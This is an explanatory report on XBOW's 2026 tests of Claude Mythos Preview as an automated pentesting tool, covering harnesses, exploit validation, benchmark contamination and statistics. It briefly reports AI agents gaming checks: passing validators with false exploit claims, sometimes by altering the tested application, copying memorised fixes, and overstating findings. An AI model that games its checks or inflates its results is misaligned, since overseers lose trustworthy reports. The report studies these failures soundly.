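# XBOW's May 2026 tests of Claude Mythos Preview as a security tool

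## What was tested, by whom and why

On 12 May 2026 XBOW, a company that sells automated security tests of websites, published an evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic AI model then available only to selected organisations. *Mythos for Offensive Security* (Ziegler, 2026) reported a large advance over earlier models in finding flaws that an attacker could use against a web application. The model did best when it had both a running copy of the site and its source code. Its judgement was mixed. It read rules too literally and tended to overstate how much its findings mattered in practice. It was also expensive, and XBOW estimated that a cheaper model given more time could reach higher accuracy for less money.

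### The model

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. It is a general-purpose language model, a system that writes text and code in response to instructions, and Anthropic did not set out to train it for hacking. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's own technical account, attributes the model's security skills to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy.

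Earlier models could find flaws but were poor at writing exploits, the code or steps that put a flaw to use. Carlini and colleagues had asked Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's strongest public model, to turn flaws it had found in the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine into working exploits. It succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. When they repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced 181 working exploits.

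Anthropic therefore restricted access to the model and set up a programme for its defensive use. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists eleven outside partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access, and Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits. The programme was meant to give defenders time to repair the most important systems before models of similar ability became widely available. Anthropic had no plan to release Mythos Preview generally, but it hoped to release models of that class once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous outputs.

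The length of the head start was uncertain. Logan Graham leads Anthropic's frontier red team, which probes the company's models for dangerous abilities. In an interview for Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks*, he said he expected other companies to release comparable models in six to eighteen months.

Newer models have since replaced Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* names Mythos 5 as the successor, and Anthropic's *Model deprecations* gives 9 June 2026 as the date the company stopped recommending Mythos Preview.

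### The company

Oege de Moor, the creator of the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, founded XBOW in January 2024. In March 2026 the company raised $120 million at a valuation of more than $1 billion (XBOW, 2026). XBOW sells automated penetration tests, or pentests, which are authorised attacks on running systems to find flaws that a real attacker could use.

Human specialists have traditionally done this work. According to the company's own figures (XBOW, 2025), a conventional pentest takes 35 to 100 days from scheduling to final report and often costs between $10,000 and $35,000. XBOW's on-demand version starts at $4,000, and the company promises a report within five business days. In June 2025 its system reached first place on the global leaderboard of HackerOne, a platform where businesses pay outsiders to report flaws in their software.

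XBOW does not tie this product to any one AI model. It runs the models of several providers, assigns each task to whichever currently does it best, and swaps them as new ones appear, as XBOW explains to customers. Every new model is thus a candidate part for the machine, and the company has a standing reason to measure it. (It also sells the surrounding software that the evaluation found the model to need, which gives it a commercial interest in the answer.)

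XBOW put together a team of ten experts from different parts of the company to test Mythos Preview. They ran the web benchmark that XBOW uses for every model, in which the system has to find and exploit a known vulnerability in open-source applications frozen at a vulnerable version. They then went further than usual, examining the model's judgement about threats, reported findings and the safety of commands. They also compared its reading of source code with its handling of live sites, tried it on programs other than web applications, and checked whether it could click the right button in a browser.

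Some of the ten worked with the model interactively. They gave it XBOW's own source code, and it found several weaknesses worth fixing, though none that Ziegler considered terrible. They also gave it open-source software, and by the end of the first week they had a batch of new vulnerabilities to report. One tester thought it was much closer to "just go and find something" than any earlier model. Ziegler didn't say how many flaws the model found or what another model would have found in the same week, so these results reflect the testers' impressions, while the measured comparisons come from the benchmarks.

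### One web application, tested several ways

The evaluation turns on a few distinctions that are easy to blur, and a small example keeps them apart.

Suppose a bank lets customers view their accounts on the web, and the address of one customer's account page ends in "acct=1001". The bank's server takes that number from the request, looks up the account and sends back the balance. But the programmer forgot to make the server check that the account belongs to the logged-in customer. If she changes 1001 to 1002 in the address bar, she sees a stranger's balance. This flaw is common, and Montana State University's *Insecure Direct Object References* explains it with a nearly identical example. The fix is to make the server check, on every request for a record, that the user is allowed to see it.

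There are two ways to find the bank's mistake. In a source code audit, someone reads the program without attacking a running copy. The auditor finds the line that puts the account number into the database query and sees that no earlier line compares the number with the logged-in user. In a pentest, someone logs in to a live site, meaning a running copy that accepts requests, and changes the account number to see what comes back. NIST, the US standards agency, gives several definitions of the practice in *penetration testing*. In one, testers imitate real-world attacks, often on real systems and data, with the tools that attackers use. Others add that testers work under set constraints, which for the bank would presumably include leaving balances unchanged.

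A pentest done without access to the source code is a "black box" test. Our tester has to notice the account number among everything a visitor could tamper with, and think of changing it. In a "white box" test, she has the source code, so she can find the careless line first and go straight to the right request. IEEE's *Penetration Testing* defines these terms by how much the tester knows in general, including documentation and network diagrams, and adds "gray box" for partial knowledge, such as an ordinary user's login. XBOW uses the terms more narrowly. In *GPT-5.5* (Ziegler, 2026), the difference is whether the system has the source code. Attackers usually don't have it, but customers who order a pentest often provide it to get a more complete test.

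Auditors and white-box pentesters both read the site's code, but pentesters can also send requests to the site and watch how it responds.

That matters because finding a flaw doesn't prove that anyone can exploit it. The auditor's note about the missing check is only a lead. The bank may run another program in front of its server that rejects any request for an account other than the customer's own. In that case the code is careless, but nobody can use it to read a stranger's balance. To find out, the pentester creates two test customers and puts a distinctive phrase in the second one's account. She then logs in as the first customer and requests the second one's page. If the phrase comes back, the flaw is exploitable, and a short program can confirm this without relying on anyone's judgment.

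A demonstration of this sort is a validated exploit. This requirement is stricter for AI models than for people because a language model can write a convincing report of a flaw that does not exist. Writing for XBOW, Ciccone (2026) argues in *Mythos and GPT-5.5 Will Find a Lot of Vulnerabilities. Is That Enough?* that a plausible finding remains a hypothesis until someone can reproduce it, and that the check must be independent of the model's own account. Most of XBOW's validators are fixed tests that give the same answer each time. For flaws in complicated business logic, where no such test is available, the company checks the finding against a generated description of the threats to the application, which is weaker proof.

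### The model and its harness

A language model can only write text, so it cannot change the number in the bank's address bar itself. Other software has to describe the target to the model, run the command the model writes against the site, and return the response as text. The cycle repeats until the system has an exploit or runs out of attempts. This surrounding software is called the harness, and Ziegler describes a model without one as "a brain without a body". The harness supplies the tools, instructions, memory and checks.

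Harnesses vary a great deal. Carlini and colleagues used a simple one to search for unknown flaws. They placed a program and its source code in an isolated computing environment, started Claude Code (Anthropic's tool for letting a model work on software) with Mythos Preview inside it, and gave it a one-paragraph prompt that essentially asked it to find a vulnerability. To avoid finding the same bug hundreds of times, they had the model rank the program's files from 1 to 5 by how likely each was to contain an interesting bug, then set separate copies to work on different files, starting with the most likely. At the end, another copy reviewed each report and filtered out the trivial ones. Ziegler describes the Glasswing work as source code auditing, which fits its emphasis but is slightly incomplete for this harness, because the model also ran the program to check suspected bugs.

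XBOW's harness is more elaborate. de Moor and Ziegler (2025), in *XBOW Unleashes GPT-5’s Hidden Hacking Power, Doubling Performance*, describe tools built to suit language models rather than people, agents that specialise in different classes of vulnerability, and a central coordinator that decides what to examine and keeps track of what the team has learned. (An agent here is a model working through a task step by step with tools.)

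The same post argues that the harness can determine how capable a model appears. OpenAI had found that GPT-5 performed about as well as its earlier model o3 on hacking exercises. In XBOW's system, GPT-5 passed 79% of the company's benchmark, compared with 55% for the previous combination of Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini models. De Moor and Ziegler credited their platform with bringing out the difference. Their figures don't show how much of it the platform caused, because the two companies used different exercises and compared GPT-5 with different predecessors. But they are a good reason not to attribute a score to the model alone.

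XBOW tested Mythos Preview inside Claude Code and as the model running XBOW's own agents. Ziegler kept the two settings separate because tools, instructions and access to a live site all affect the outcome. People who discuss what "Mythos" can do may mean the model alone or the model in a particular harness, and a result for one may not hold for another.

### From invitation to publication

Anthropic invited XBOW to help assess the model about two months before the evaluation appeared, so around mid-March 2026, some weeks before the public announcement. Many of XBOW's comparisons use Opus 4.6 as the baseline because it was Anthropic's newest model at the time.

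Two more models came out before XBOW could publish. Anthropic released Opus 4.7 on 16 April, and *Smaller Bites, Bigger Meals* (Ziegler, 2026) reported XBOW's tests of it the same day. The model looked weak at first, until XBOW noticed that it worked in smaller steps than its predecessor, so a limit on the number of steps penalised it unfairly. This finding later affected how XBOW presented the Mythos results.

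On 23 April OpenAI released GPT-5.5, and XBOW published two posts about it. Ziegler, in the post on the tests, judged it broadly comparable to Mythos. In the other, *GPT-5.5*, XBOW leaders Waisman and de Moor (2026) attacked Anthropic's restricted release as a "private club" that shut out smaller organisations such as regional hospitals, and announced that XBOW was partnering with OpenAI. If they and Ziegler were right about GPT-5.5, the head start that Graham had put at six months or more lasted sixteen days.

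By the time the Mythos evaluation came out on 12 May, XBOW could compare the model with both Opus 4.6 and a rival already in public use. Ten days later, Anthropic quoted XBOW's praise for the model's precision in the first update to *Project Glasswing* (2026), but left out XBOW's reservations about judgement and cost.

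## Building the web test and deciding what counts as a pass

XBOW hired pentesting firms to write 104 new exercises for its first benchmark, so that no model could have memorised the answers. In each exercise, the tester had to capture a "flag", text that only a successful exploit could reach. De Moor (2024), in *XBOW now matches the capabilities of a top human pentester*, reported that the company's system solved 85% of them, the same as the best of five human testers. Within about a year the exercises had become too easy, so XBOW collected harder cases from open-source projects that its agents had attacked (XBOW, *Agents Built From Alloys*). XBOW tested Mythos Preview on cases of this later kind.

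XBOW builds each test case from an open-source application in which someone found a real vulnerability, running a saved copy of the vulnerable version as a website. The copy stays the same even if the maintainers have since fixed the flaw, so XBOW knows there is a vulnerability to find and can test every new model on the same site. On a customer's system, nobody knows how many flaws there are, so nobody can work out what share a tester missed.

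The task is narrower than a whole pentest. In the version of the benchmark XBOW described in 2025, the company pointed the agent at one part of an application, told it what type of flaw to look for, and asked it to demonstrate one. In a customer's pentest, a coordinating program hands out hundreds of such tasks. Ziegler doesn't say whether the 2026 test kept this format, though it did keep the limit on actions. If the format was the same, the score leaves out much of the work of deciding where to look.

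### One case from start to finish

Suppose a choir's website runs on an open-source program that lets members download sheet music, and a flaw in version 2.3's download feature lets a visitor fetch private files from the server. XBOW installs version 2.3 and puts a long random string in a file on the server that no visitor should be able to read. Dolan-Gavitt (2025), in *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives*, calls such a string a canary. An agent can't guess the string, so an agent that produces it must have found some way to read the file.

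The agent receives its assignment, the site's address and, in the white-box version, the source code. Its actions might be commands, short Python scripts or runs of XBOW's own tools, and the harness checks that each one is safe before running it.

In a hypothetical run, the agent spends its first dozen actions learning how the site works and the next fifteen testing a theory about the login page, without success. At action 31 the server returns an odd error, and the agent writes that the download feature is critically vulnerable. That earns no credit, because a harmless bug could produce the same error. At action 44 a script retrieves the private file. A separate program compares the string in it with the one XBOW planted, finds a match, and records a pass. If the agent had still been investigating the error at action 80, XBOW would have stopped the run and counted a miss, however close the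 agent was to succeeding.

The limit of eighty actions is fairly generous. According to de Moor and Ziegler, the median successful run in 2025 took 17 actions with GPT-5 and 24 with XBOW's previous combination of models. Agents sometimes succeed after the eightieth action, but XBOW stops there because long runs accumulate misunderstandings and false assumptions, and starting a new agent is a better use of the same effort. In real pentests, the company gives its agents several tries at a target, so its product may well find a flaw that a model missed in the benchmark. The limit counts a one-line command and a long script as one action each, which caused the trouble with Opus 4.7.

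### Why a convincing report earns nothing

Ziegler writes the pass rule as "PoC||GTFO", a crude old hacker slogan meaning "show a proof of concept or get out". A proof of concept is a working demonstration, and the two bars mean "or" in many programming languages.

XBOW's Dolan-Gavitt justified this strictness with a medical example. In it, one person in 10,000 has a disease, and a test is right 99% of the time for both sick and healthy people. Among a million people, the test will catch 99 of the 100 who are sick, but it will also flag 9,999 who are healthy. Someone who tests positive therefore has only about a 1% chance of having the disease. Exploitable flaws are also rare compared with the number of places where a model might suspect one, so even a model that reads code fairly accurately can produce mostly false reports.

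Something like this happened when Mythos Preview examined curl, a program for transferring data that runs on billions of devices. Curl's lead developer gives the result in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026). The report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, where confirmation meant that the AI had gone back and inspected the source code again. Curl's security team spent hours on them and kept one, of low severity. Three concerned behaviour that the documentation already described, and the fourth was an ordinary bug. Curl is an unusually well-tested program with few flaws left to find, so a high share of false alarms is what the medical example would predict. (Stenberg found the report's twenty or so ordinary bugs much more reliable.)

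False reports take much more work to check than to write. Curl had already closed its bug bounty programme, and LWN's *Stenberg: The end of the curl bug-bounty program* quotes Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, on the mental toll of "never-ending slop submissions". Under XBOW's rule, the system that reports a flaw must also prove it.

The rule works only if the program that checks the proof is reliable. Ziegler (2026), in *We Ran 1,060 Autonomous Attacks. Here's What the Industry Gets Wrong*, says that XBOW never uses the agents that find flaws to confirm them. But an agent can still get false claims past a separate checker. *RECEIPT* (Lyu, Shieh and colleagues, 2026) studied this with cross-site scripting, a type of flaw that lets an attacker run code in another user's browser. With a simple check that tested only whether the code ran, the agent claimed 111 vulnerabilities, of which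 10 were real. Agents had passed the check without a real attack, in some cases by altering the application they were testing. The researchers then replayed every claimed exploit in a fresh copy of the application, with only the access a real attacker would have. This stricter check let no false claims through.

XBOW has had similar trouble. Dolan-Gavitt described three times a model fooled his checks for cross-site scripting, and de Moor and Ziegler reported that the company's validator wrongly accepted some of GPT-5's cross-site scripting findings. Checks that use random strings are harder to cheat than browser checks, but they work only for flaws that expose something secret. Ziegler gives no count of false passes for Mythos Preview, and a more inventive model might produce more of them.

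Requiring strict proof also excludes some real flaws from the score. A model may find the careless line in the choir's download feature, describe it correctly, and fail to build an exploit in time. In its product, XBOW can report an unproven lead as an "informational" finding, but in the benchmark it counts as a miss. The score thus combines two skills, discovering a flaw and validating it, which is how *GPT-5.5 and XBOW* (Ford, 2026) describes the company's benchmarks. It probably understates how many flaws the model noticed.

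### Two set-ups and the interactive trials

For the web benchmark, XBOW connected to Mythos Preview through its API, which lets a program send text to the model and receive its replies. XBOW's agents supplied everything else, including the attack tools, the safety check on each action and the validator. No person intervened after a run started.

Claude Code, the other set-up, lets a person watch and redirect the model, but it doesn't come with XBOW's attack tools or validators. Ziegler doesn't say which set-up the testers used for their interactive trials, though Claude Code would suit them better.

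Using the same agents for every model makes the comparison fairer in one respect, but XBOW developed those agents around earlier models, and their instructions may not suit a new one. After Opus 4.7 turned out to take small steps, Ziegler began testing a prompt that warned the model about the limited number of actions and asked for more ambitious ones. He mentions no such adjustment for Mythos Preview, so it might be able to score higher in XBOW's system.

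Unlike the benchmark, the interactive trials tested the model on flaws that nobody had chosen in advance. Ziegler names none of the new vulnerabilities that the model found in open-source software. This follows the convention, which Anthropic explains, that finders wait 90 days before publishing a new flaw, or about 45 days after a fix becomes available. If the trials began soon after the invitation in mid-March, the 90 days had not passed by 12 May.

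These finds are useful evidence because the model can't have read about a flaw that nobody had yet discovered. Carlini and colleagues moved their testing towards unknown flaws because, when a model succeeded on known ones, they couldn't easily tell whether it was showing new ability or remembering a solution.

### Which flaws get into the benchmark

In his May post, Ziegler describes applications "where vulnerabilities were previously discovered", without saying who discovered them. In his 16 April post, he describes them as projects "where we found an actual vulnerability in the past". So the set can't include a flaw that every earlier XBOW system overlooked.

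Because the benchmark includes only flaws that XBOW already knew about, it is easier than real-world testing. A model that misses 10% of the cases would almost certainly miss a larger share of all the flaws in those applications. The benchmark also can't show whether a model that solves every case would have found flaws that XBOW missed. The white-box version was already close to being fully solved in April, when Ziegler wrote that GPT-5.5 had effectively killed it.

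One likely reason strong models still miss some cases is that the earlier systems had many more attempts. In 2025 Dolan-Gavitt described a search that began with about 25 million repositories on Docker Hub, a public library of packaged software. XBOW picked out the realistic web applications and attacked each one 100 times for each of several types of flaw. If the benchmark includes flaws from this search, XBOW may have found some of them in only one of those 100 attempts.

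Cross-site scripting may dominate the benchmark, since it made up just over half of the vulnerabilities that XBOW reported from the same search. Missing permission checks, like the one in the bank example, are hard to validate automatically, and a company that collects only flaws it can validate will collect fewer of them. XBOW has not published the mix of flaws in its benchmark, so this is only a suspicion. Ziegler acknowledges another gap: the source code alone is enough to reveal every flaw in the set, although many exploitable flaws come from how an application is configured or deployed.

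The models used to find the cases may also have affected the results. When XBOW compared Anthropic's Sonnet 4.0 with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the two tended to succeed on the same cases, but their correlation of 0.46 was the lowest of any pair it tested. A set of flaws found mostly by one family of models could therefore favour later models from that family. Anthropic's models were XBOW's best for much of the period before mid-2025, which might have given Mythos Preview a small advantage over GPT-5.5, but XBOW has not published enough data to measure it.

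Some newer tests avoid the ceiling. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes a set of challenges on real software and hardware, with no planted flaws and no set way to solve them. GPT-6 Astra, a much later model than Mythos Preview, solved none of the challenges in the hardest category. But testers can't calculate a miss rate, the figure XBOW most wants, without knowing how many flaws exist.

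### Could the model have remembered the answer?

When XBOW replaced its specially written exercises with flaws found in open-source software, it could no longer guarantee that a model hadn't been trained on the solutions. XBOW reports the flaws it finds to the maintainers, and many later appear in public databases along with the fixes, which can then end up in the training data of newer models.

In *Discovery or Memorization?*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) provide the best direct evidence of how much this matters. They took 20 known flaws in web applications and disguised the software, changing its name, version number and other details that might identify it. They tested six AI systems on the disguised applications and on versions with the identity restored, with and without source code. The systems found the flaw in 21% of attempts when the software was disguised and in 41% when its identity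 was restored. On one file-sharing program, success rose from 2 of 12 attempts to all 12.

Not all of that gain is cheating. A human attacker who recognises a program also benefits from knowing how it works, and Yang and colleagues found explicit references to past or suspected vulnerabilities in only about a quarter of the undisguised attempts. Recognition sometimes hurt performance by leading a system to look for the wrong historical flaw. The sample was small, with one run per combination, and did not include Mythos Preview. The security company Endor Labs found the same problem when it had Claude Fable 5, a closer relative of Mythos Preview, repair known flaws. It confirmed 29 cases of cheating with one coding tool, and in 28 of them the model had reproduced remembered material, such as comments copied word for word from the official repair.

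XBOW's pass rule offers some protection against memorization. *ExploitBench* (2026), which also uses public flaws, changes details between rounds so that an exploit copied from a published account fails. Its audit flagged 429 exploits that hard-coded such details, and none received credit. *CyberEvolver* (2026) points out that an agent that has memorized the public facts about a web flaw must still adapt an exploit to the running target and satisfy the checker. In the choir example, a model that has memorized the announcement of version 2.4 still has to fetch the random string, but the announcement narrows its search, which helps considerably when there are many dead ends.

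XBOW runs the same cases on every model, so no model gets an easier set. This is a real strength, because most companies publish scores on different exercises. But it doesn't remove the advantage a model gets from having material about the cases in its training data. That advantage would cancel out only if every model's training data covered the cases equally, and there has been more opportunity for such material to enter the data of later models. The concern is therefore greater for comparisons across several generations than for Mythos Preview against Opus 4.6. XBOW could measure the effect by disguising its applications and running the same models again, but Ziegler reports no such test.

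## Turning passes and misses into a comparison of models

### Fewer misses than Opus 4.6

XBOW records each benchmark case as a pass or a miss and mainly tracks the miss rate, the share of known flaws that a model fails to exploit within the limit. Ziegler reported in May that, without source code, Mythos Preview had 42% fewer misses than Opus 4.6. When both models had the source code, Mythos Preview had 55% fewer.

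These percentages are reductions in a miss rate that was already fairly low. In his April post on GPT-5.5, Ziegler put Opus 4.6's miss rate at 18%. If the May runs started from the same rate, then out of 100 flaws Opus 4.6 would have missed 18 and Mythos Preview 10 or 11. Mythos Preview would therefore have found about 90 flaws to Opus 4.6's 82, an increase of 9%. "42% fewer misses" describes the same result as "9% more finds", but it is closer to what a customer cares about, because an attacker can still exploit the flaws that a pentest misses.

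The 55% figure is harder to interpret because Ziegler's text doesn't give the initial miss rate. Opus 4.6 presumably missed fewer flaws when it could read the source code. Suppose it missed 8 in 100. A 55% cut would reduce that to 3.6, so Mythos Preview would find 4.4 more flaws, compared with 7.6 more from the 42% cut without source code. The larger percentage cut could therefore mean fewer extra flaws found. Ziegler took the 55% figure as the first sign that Mythos Preview reads code even better than it writes it. He may be right, but the two percentages alone are weak evidence.

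Mythos Preview's advantage over GPT-5.5 is much less clear. In the April post, GPT-5 missed 40% of the flaws, Opus 4.6 missed 18% and GPT-5.5 missed 10%. Cutting Opus 4.6's 18% by 42% would put Mythos Preview at 10.4%, about level with GPT-5.5. In XBOW's June announcement, Ford wrote that GPT-5.5 had reduced misses by 44% compared with Opus 4.6, which matches the fall from 18% to 10%. Rounding could account for the whole difference between the 42% and 44% reductions.

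This is only a rough check, because XBOW may have used different cases or settings in different posts. GPT-5's scores are a good reason to suspect that it did. GPT-5 passed 79% of XBOW's internal benchmark in August 2025, according to de Moor and Ziegler, but its 40% miss rate in April 2026 means it passed only 60%. The August post apparently also had a chart, which Kellogg (2025), in *GPT-5 is massively better at offensive cybersecurity (hacking & pen testing)*, read as showing about 85% with the model set to reason at length before acting. GPT-5 is unlikely to have become that much worse at hacking in eight months, so the test probably became harder, as it had before.

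A second mismatch is that the 42% comes from runs without source code, while the April post doesn't say whether its 10% and 18% cover only those runs or include white-box ones too. XBOW has at least stood by the April figures. CyberScoop's *AI’s ‘middle class’ has gotten dramatically better at hacking*, an August 2026 article about the company's mid-year research, repeats the 40% for GPT-5 and the 10% for GPT-5.5. The comparison between Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 is safer than comparisons based on these figures because Ziegler reported it as a single result.

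### Large steps and small steps

A miss rate also depends on when the tester ends a run. XBOW stops after eighty actions, which seems fair only if the models being compared do similar amounts of work per action.

Suppose two agents suspect that the download feature on the choir's website is vulnerable and want to try twenty file names. The first writes one script that tries all twenty and prints the results. The second requests the files one at a time, reading each reply before making the next request. They have done the same work, but the first agent has used one of its eighty actions and the second has used twenty.

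Opus 4.7 behaved like the second agent. When Ziegler compared models after a fixed number of completions (model replies, each of which is one action here), Opus 4.7 had found noticeably fewer vulnerabilities than its predecessors. This surprised him because new versions are rarely worse than old ones. He saw in the runs that Opus 4.6 wrote long scripts that tried several things at once, while Opus 4.7 took small, targeted steps. The year before, De Moor and Ziegler had seen GPT-5 go to the other extreme, packing long sequences of commands into one action, including the next stage of the attack in case the first stage worked.

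Ziegler then counted tokens, the words and pieces of words that a language model reads and writes. Opus 4.7 did better than Opus 4.6 by this measure, because it needed fewer tokens to find a vulnerability even though it needed more actions. It also spent less time running commands. Ziegler couldn't compare how long the models took to reply, because XBOW had a pre-release version of Opus 4.7. Even at its highest effort setting, Opus 4.7 took far smaller steps than other models.

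The ranking can flip depending on whether the test limits actions or tokens. Suppose the first agent writes 1,000 tokens per action and the second writes 250. With a limit of eighty actions, the first can write 80,000 tokens and the second only 20,000. With a limit of 20,000 tokens each, the first gets twenty actions and the second still gets eighty. The token limit removes the advantage that the action limit gives to an agent that writes long scripts.

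For this reason XBOW left Opus 4.7 off the main chart of web results in the Mythos evaluation. Ziegler said so in a note and linked to the explanation, which is better than printing a score he thought misleading. But the chart therefore left out the newest Anthropic model available to the public.

Mythos Preview did well both per action and per token. It found vulnerabilities in significantly fewer steps than Opus 4.6, though its lead over GPT-5.5 was smaller. Ziegler thought its advantage was much clearer per token, and wrote that the model homed in on flaws with "absolutely unprecedented precision". Ziegler means something closer to economy, as Mythos Preview wrote less before it reached a working exploit. In statistics, precision usually means the share of reported findings that are real.

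A token budget is a better basis for comparing models with different habits, but it has its own problems. Developers split text into tokens differently, so 20,000 tokens from Anthropic and 20,000 from OpenAI are not exactly the same amount of text. XBOW's budget also counts only the tokens that the model writes. The model has to read the conversation so far before each action, so an agent that takes many small steps reads far more for the same amount of writing. Token prices also vary widely between models, so the same budget can cost much more with one model than with another.

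The length of the run can also change how models rank. XBOW's *Grok 4.5 Poised To Take Over the Middle of the AI Security Market*, from July 2026, reports that xAI's Grok 4.5 eventually solved about 93% of the benchmark at a fixed number of iterations, slightly more than Mythos Preview or GPT-5.5. On shorter runs, both older models did better than Grok.

XBOW found that Mythos Preview outperformed GPT-5.5 token for token, but *How good is Mythos?*, an analysis from the newsletter Point Estimate that Ziegler cites, concluded that the two models were about tied on other security tests with the same token budget. Those tests involved different tasks, such as working through a simulated company network, so both results could be right.

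### What odds do to a small gap

When Ziegler switched from actions to tokens, he also replaced the pass rate with the odds of discovery, which are the hit rate divided by the miss rate. If p is the chance that a model finds a flaw, the odds are p/(1 − p). A model that finds half the flaws has odds of 1, and one that finds 90% has odds of 0.9/0.1, or 9.

Counting tokens adds new information, because it can show that one model needs fewer tokens than another, while converting pass rates to odds only puts the same results on a different scale. Ziegler introduced both changes together, so his text doesn't show how much of the "much more clear" picture came from the models and how much from the scale.

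The gap between models looks much larger in odds than in pass rates. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* describes a bar chart of XBOW's odds, with Mythos Preview near 11, GPT-5.5 at roughly 7.5, and older models between 2 and 5. Dividing the odds by the odds plus one gives the pass rate, which is 11/12, or about 91.7%, for Mythos Preview and 7.5/8.5, or about 88.2%, for GPT-5.5.

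The two models' pass rates are 3.4 percentage points apart. On the odds chart, the bar for Mythos Preview is 47% taller than the bar for GPT-5.5. On a chart of pass rates it would be only 4% taller, and the difference would be hard to see. The Decoder wrote in a caption that Mythos Preview "dominates the field", which is a natural description of the odds but would be an odd description of pass rates of 91.7% and 88.2%.

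The odds chart has a legitimate use, though, because pass rates have the opposite fault and hide real differences near the top of the scale. Going from 98% to 99% removes half of the remaining misses, a big improvement for anyone relying on the test, while going from 50% to 51% removes only one miss in fifty. Both are gains of one percentage point, but the odds roughly double in the first case, from 49 to 99, and barely move in the second, from 1 to 1.04.

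XBOW's April figures show why this matters for measuring progress. The pass rate rose by 22 points from GPT-5 to Opus 4.6 but by only 8 from Opus 4.6 to GPT-5.5, which might look like a sharp slowdown. The odds of passing tripled in the first step and doubled in the second. A model that starts from 82% cannot gain 22 points, so the odds are the fairer guide. They are also the better measure when a missed flaw is expensive and a second attempt is unlikely.

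But odds become unreliable when a model solves almost everything. On a test of 100 cases, missing two gives odds of 49 and missing only one gives odds of 99, so a single lucky success roughly doubles the score. A model that misses nothing has no finite odds. The white-box version of XBOW's benchmark is close to the point where odds become unreliable. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) converted XBOW's odds back into success rates before including them in an index of about fifteen security tests.

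The table puts the figures without a stated source-code advantage on all three scales. The fourth row is estimated from the 42% reduction, and the last two rows use The Decoder's readings.

| Result | Pass rate | Miss rate | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, April post | 60% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Opus 4.6, April post | 82% | 18% | 4.6 |
| GPT-5.5, April post | 90% | 10% | 9 |
| Mythos Preview, 42% below Opus 4.6 | 89.6% | 10.4% | 8.6 |
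| GPT-5.5, odds chart | 88.2% | 11.8% | 7.5 |
| Mythos Preview, odds chart | 91.7% | 8.3% | 11 |

The rows don't quite agree. GPT-5.5 missed 10% of the flaws in April but about 11.8% on the odds chart. That 1.8-point difference is more than half of the gap between GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview on the chart. The figures for Opus 4.6 also conflict. If its bar is no higher than 5, it missed at least 16.7% of the flaws, and Mythos Preview's 8.3% would be a reduction of at least 50%, but Ziegler reported 42%.

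A small error in reading the height of a tall bar off the chart could explain part of this. XBOW may also have used a different budget for the chart or run the models again. Epoch AI tried to confirm further details of the benchmark with XBOW but could not. Whatever the cause, XBOW's figures for GPT-5.5 vary enough that the order of the two best models deserves little weight.

### How many cases it would take

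XBOW's text gives neither the number of cases nor any error bars, so the 3.4-point gap in overall web scores could be real or due to chance, depending on how many flaws XBOW tested. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum by a writer with a background in penetration testing, nevertheless says that XBOW's benchmark shows "a significant capability gap" between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. The essay relies partly on runs in which the models had only the source code, where the difference was larger.

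On 100 cases, 3.4 points is three or four flaws. The 95% margin of error on the difference between the two models would be about 8 points either way, so Mythos Preview could be well ahead or somewhat behind.

A standard calculation shows how large the test would have to be. Researchers commonly ask that a test declare a difference between two equally good models no more than 5% of the time, and that it detect a real difference of the expected size 80% of the time. If each model runs on its own independent set of cases, the number of cases each one needs is roughly

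n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two pass rates, and 7.85 follows from the choice of 5% and 80%. With 91.7% and 88.2%, the sum in the square brackets is about 0.180. The gap is 0.0343, and its square is about 0.00118. The answer is roughly 1,200 cases per model.

The gap between Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 is easier to establish because it is wider. With miss rates of 10.4% and 18%, the same formula gives about 330 cases per model. That is still three times the size of XBOW's first benchmark, but a company that collects flaws automatically could plausibly gather that many.

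XBOW can make do with smaller numbers than these because it runs every model on the same cases. Only the cases that one model solves and the other fails provide evidence about which is better. The more the same cases are hard for both models, the less those disagreements are due to chance. At the extreme, if Mythos Preview solved everything that GPT-5.5 solves plus another 3.4% of the cases, about 230 cases would be enough.

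In practice, each model passes some cases that the other misses. In its 2025 experiments with mixed models, XBOW found a correlation of 0.46 between Sonnet 4.0 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. If single runs of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had the same correlation, they would disagree on about 10% of cases, and XBOW would need around 660 cases to compare them. The number needed is probably somewhat higher, because XBOW calculated its correlation from solve rates, and the result of any single run also depends on chance.

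An agent may solve a case on one attempt and fail on the next, and averaging several attempts reduces this noise. Ziegler refers to a "mean pass rate", so XBOW may have done this. With enough repeats, XBOW could show conclusively that Mythos Preview does better than GPT-5.5 on these particular flaws. But running 100 cases twelve times is no substitute for running 1,200 different cases when estimating how the models will do on other websites. Several flaws from the same application, or from applications built the same way, also provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated flaws.

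Outsiders can do this calculation themselves when a test publishes its counts. *ExploitGym*, a benchmark in which a model receives an input that triggers a known flaw and has to develop it into a working exploit, has 898 cases. The best set-up with Mythos Preview solved 157 of them (17.5%), and the best with GPT-5.5 solved 120 (13.4%), a gap of 4.1 percentage points. If the models were equally good and the two sets of results were independent, a gap at least that large would turn up by chance less than 2% of the time. Mythos Preview's odds of solving a case were 37% higher than GPT-5.5's. That is a smaller lead than the 47% on XBOW's chart, but it is better established because the number of cases behind it is public.

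XBOW could allow the same check without revealing its cases by publishing four numbers: how many flaws both models found, how many only Mythos Preview found, how many only GPT-5.5 found, and how many both missed. The company shared the data from its 2025 experiments with mixed models and invited readers to look for anything it had missed.

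## What happens when the model loses the source code or the live site

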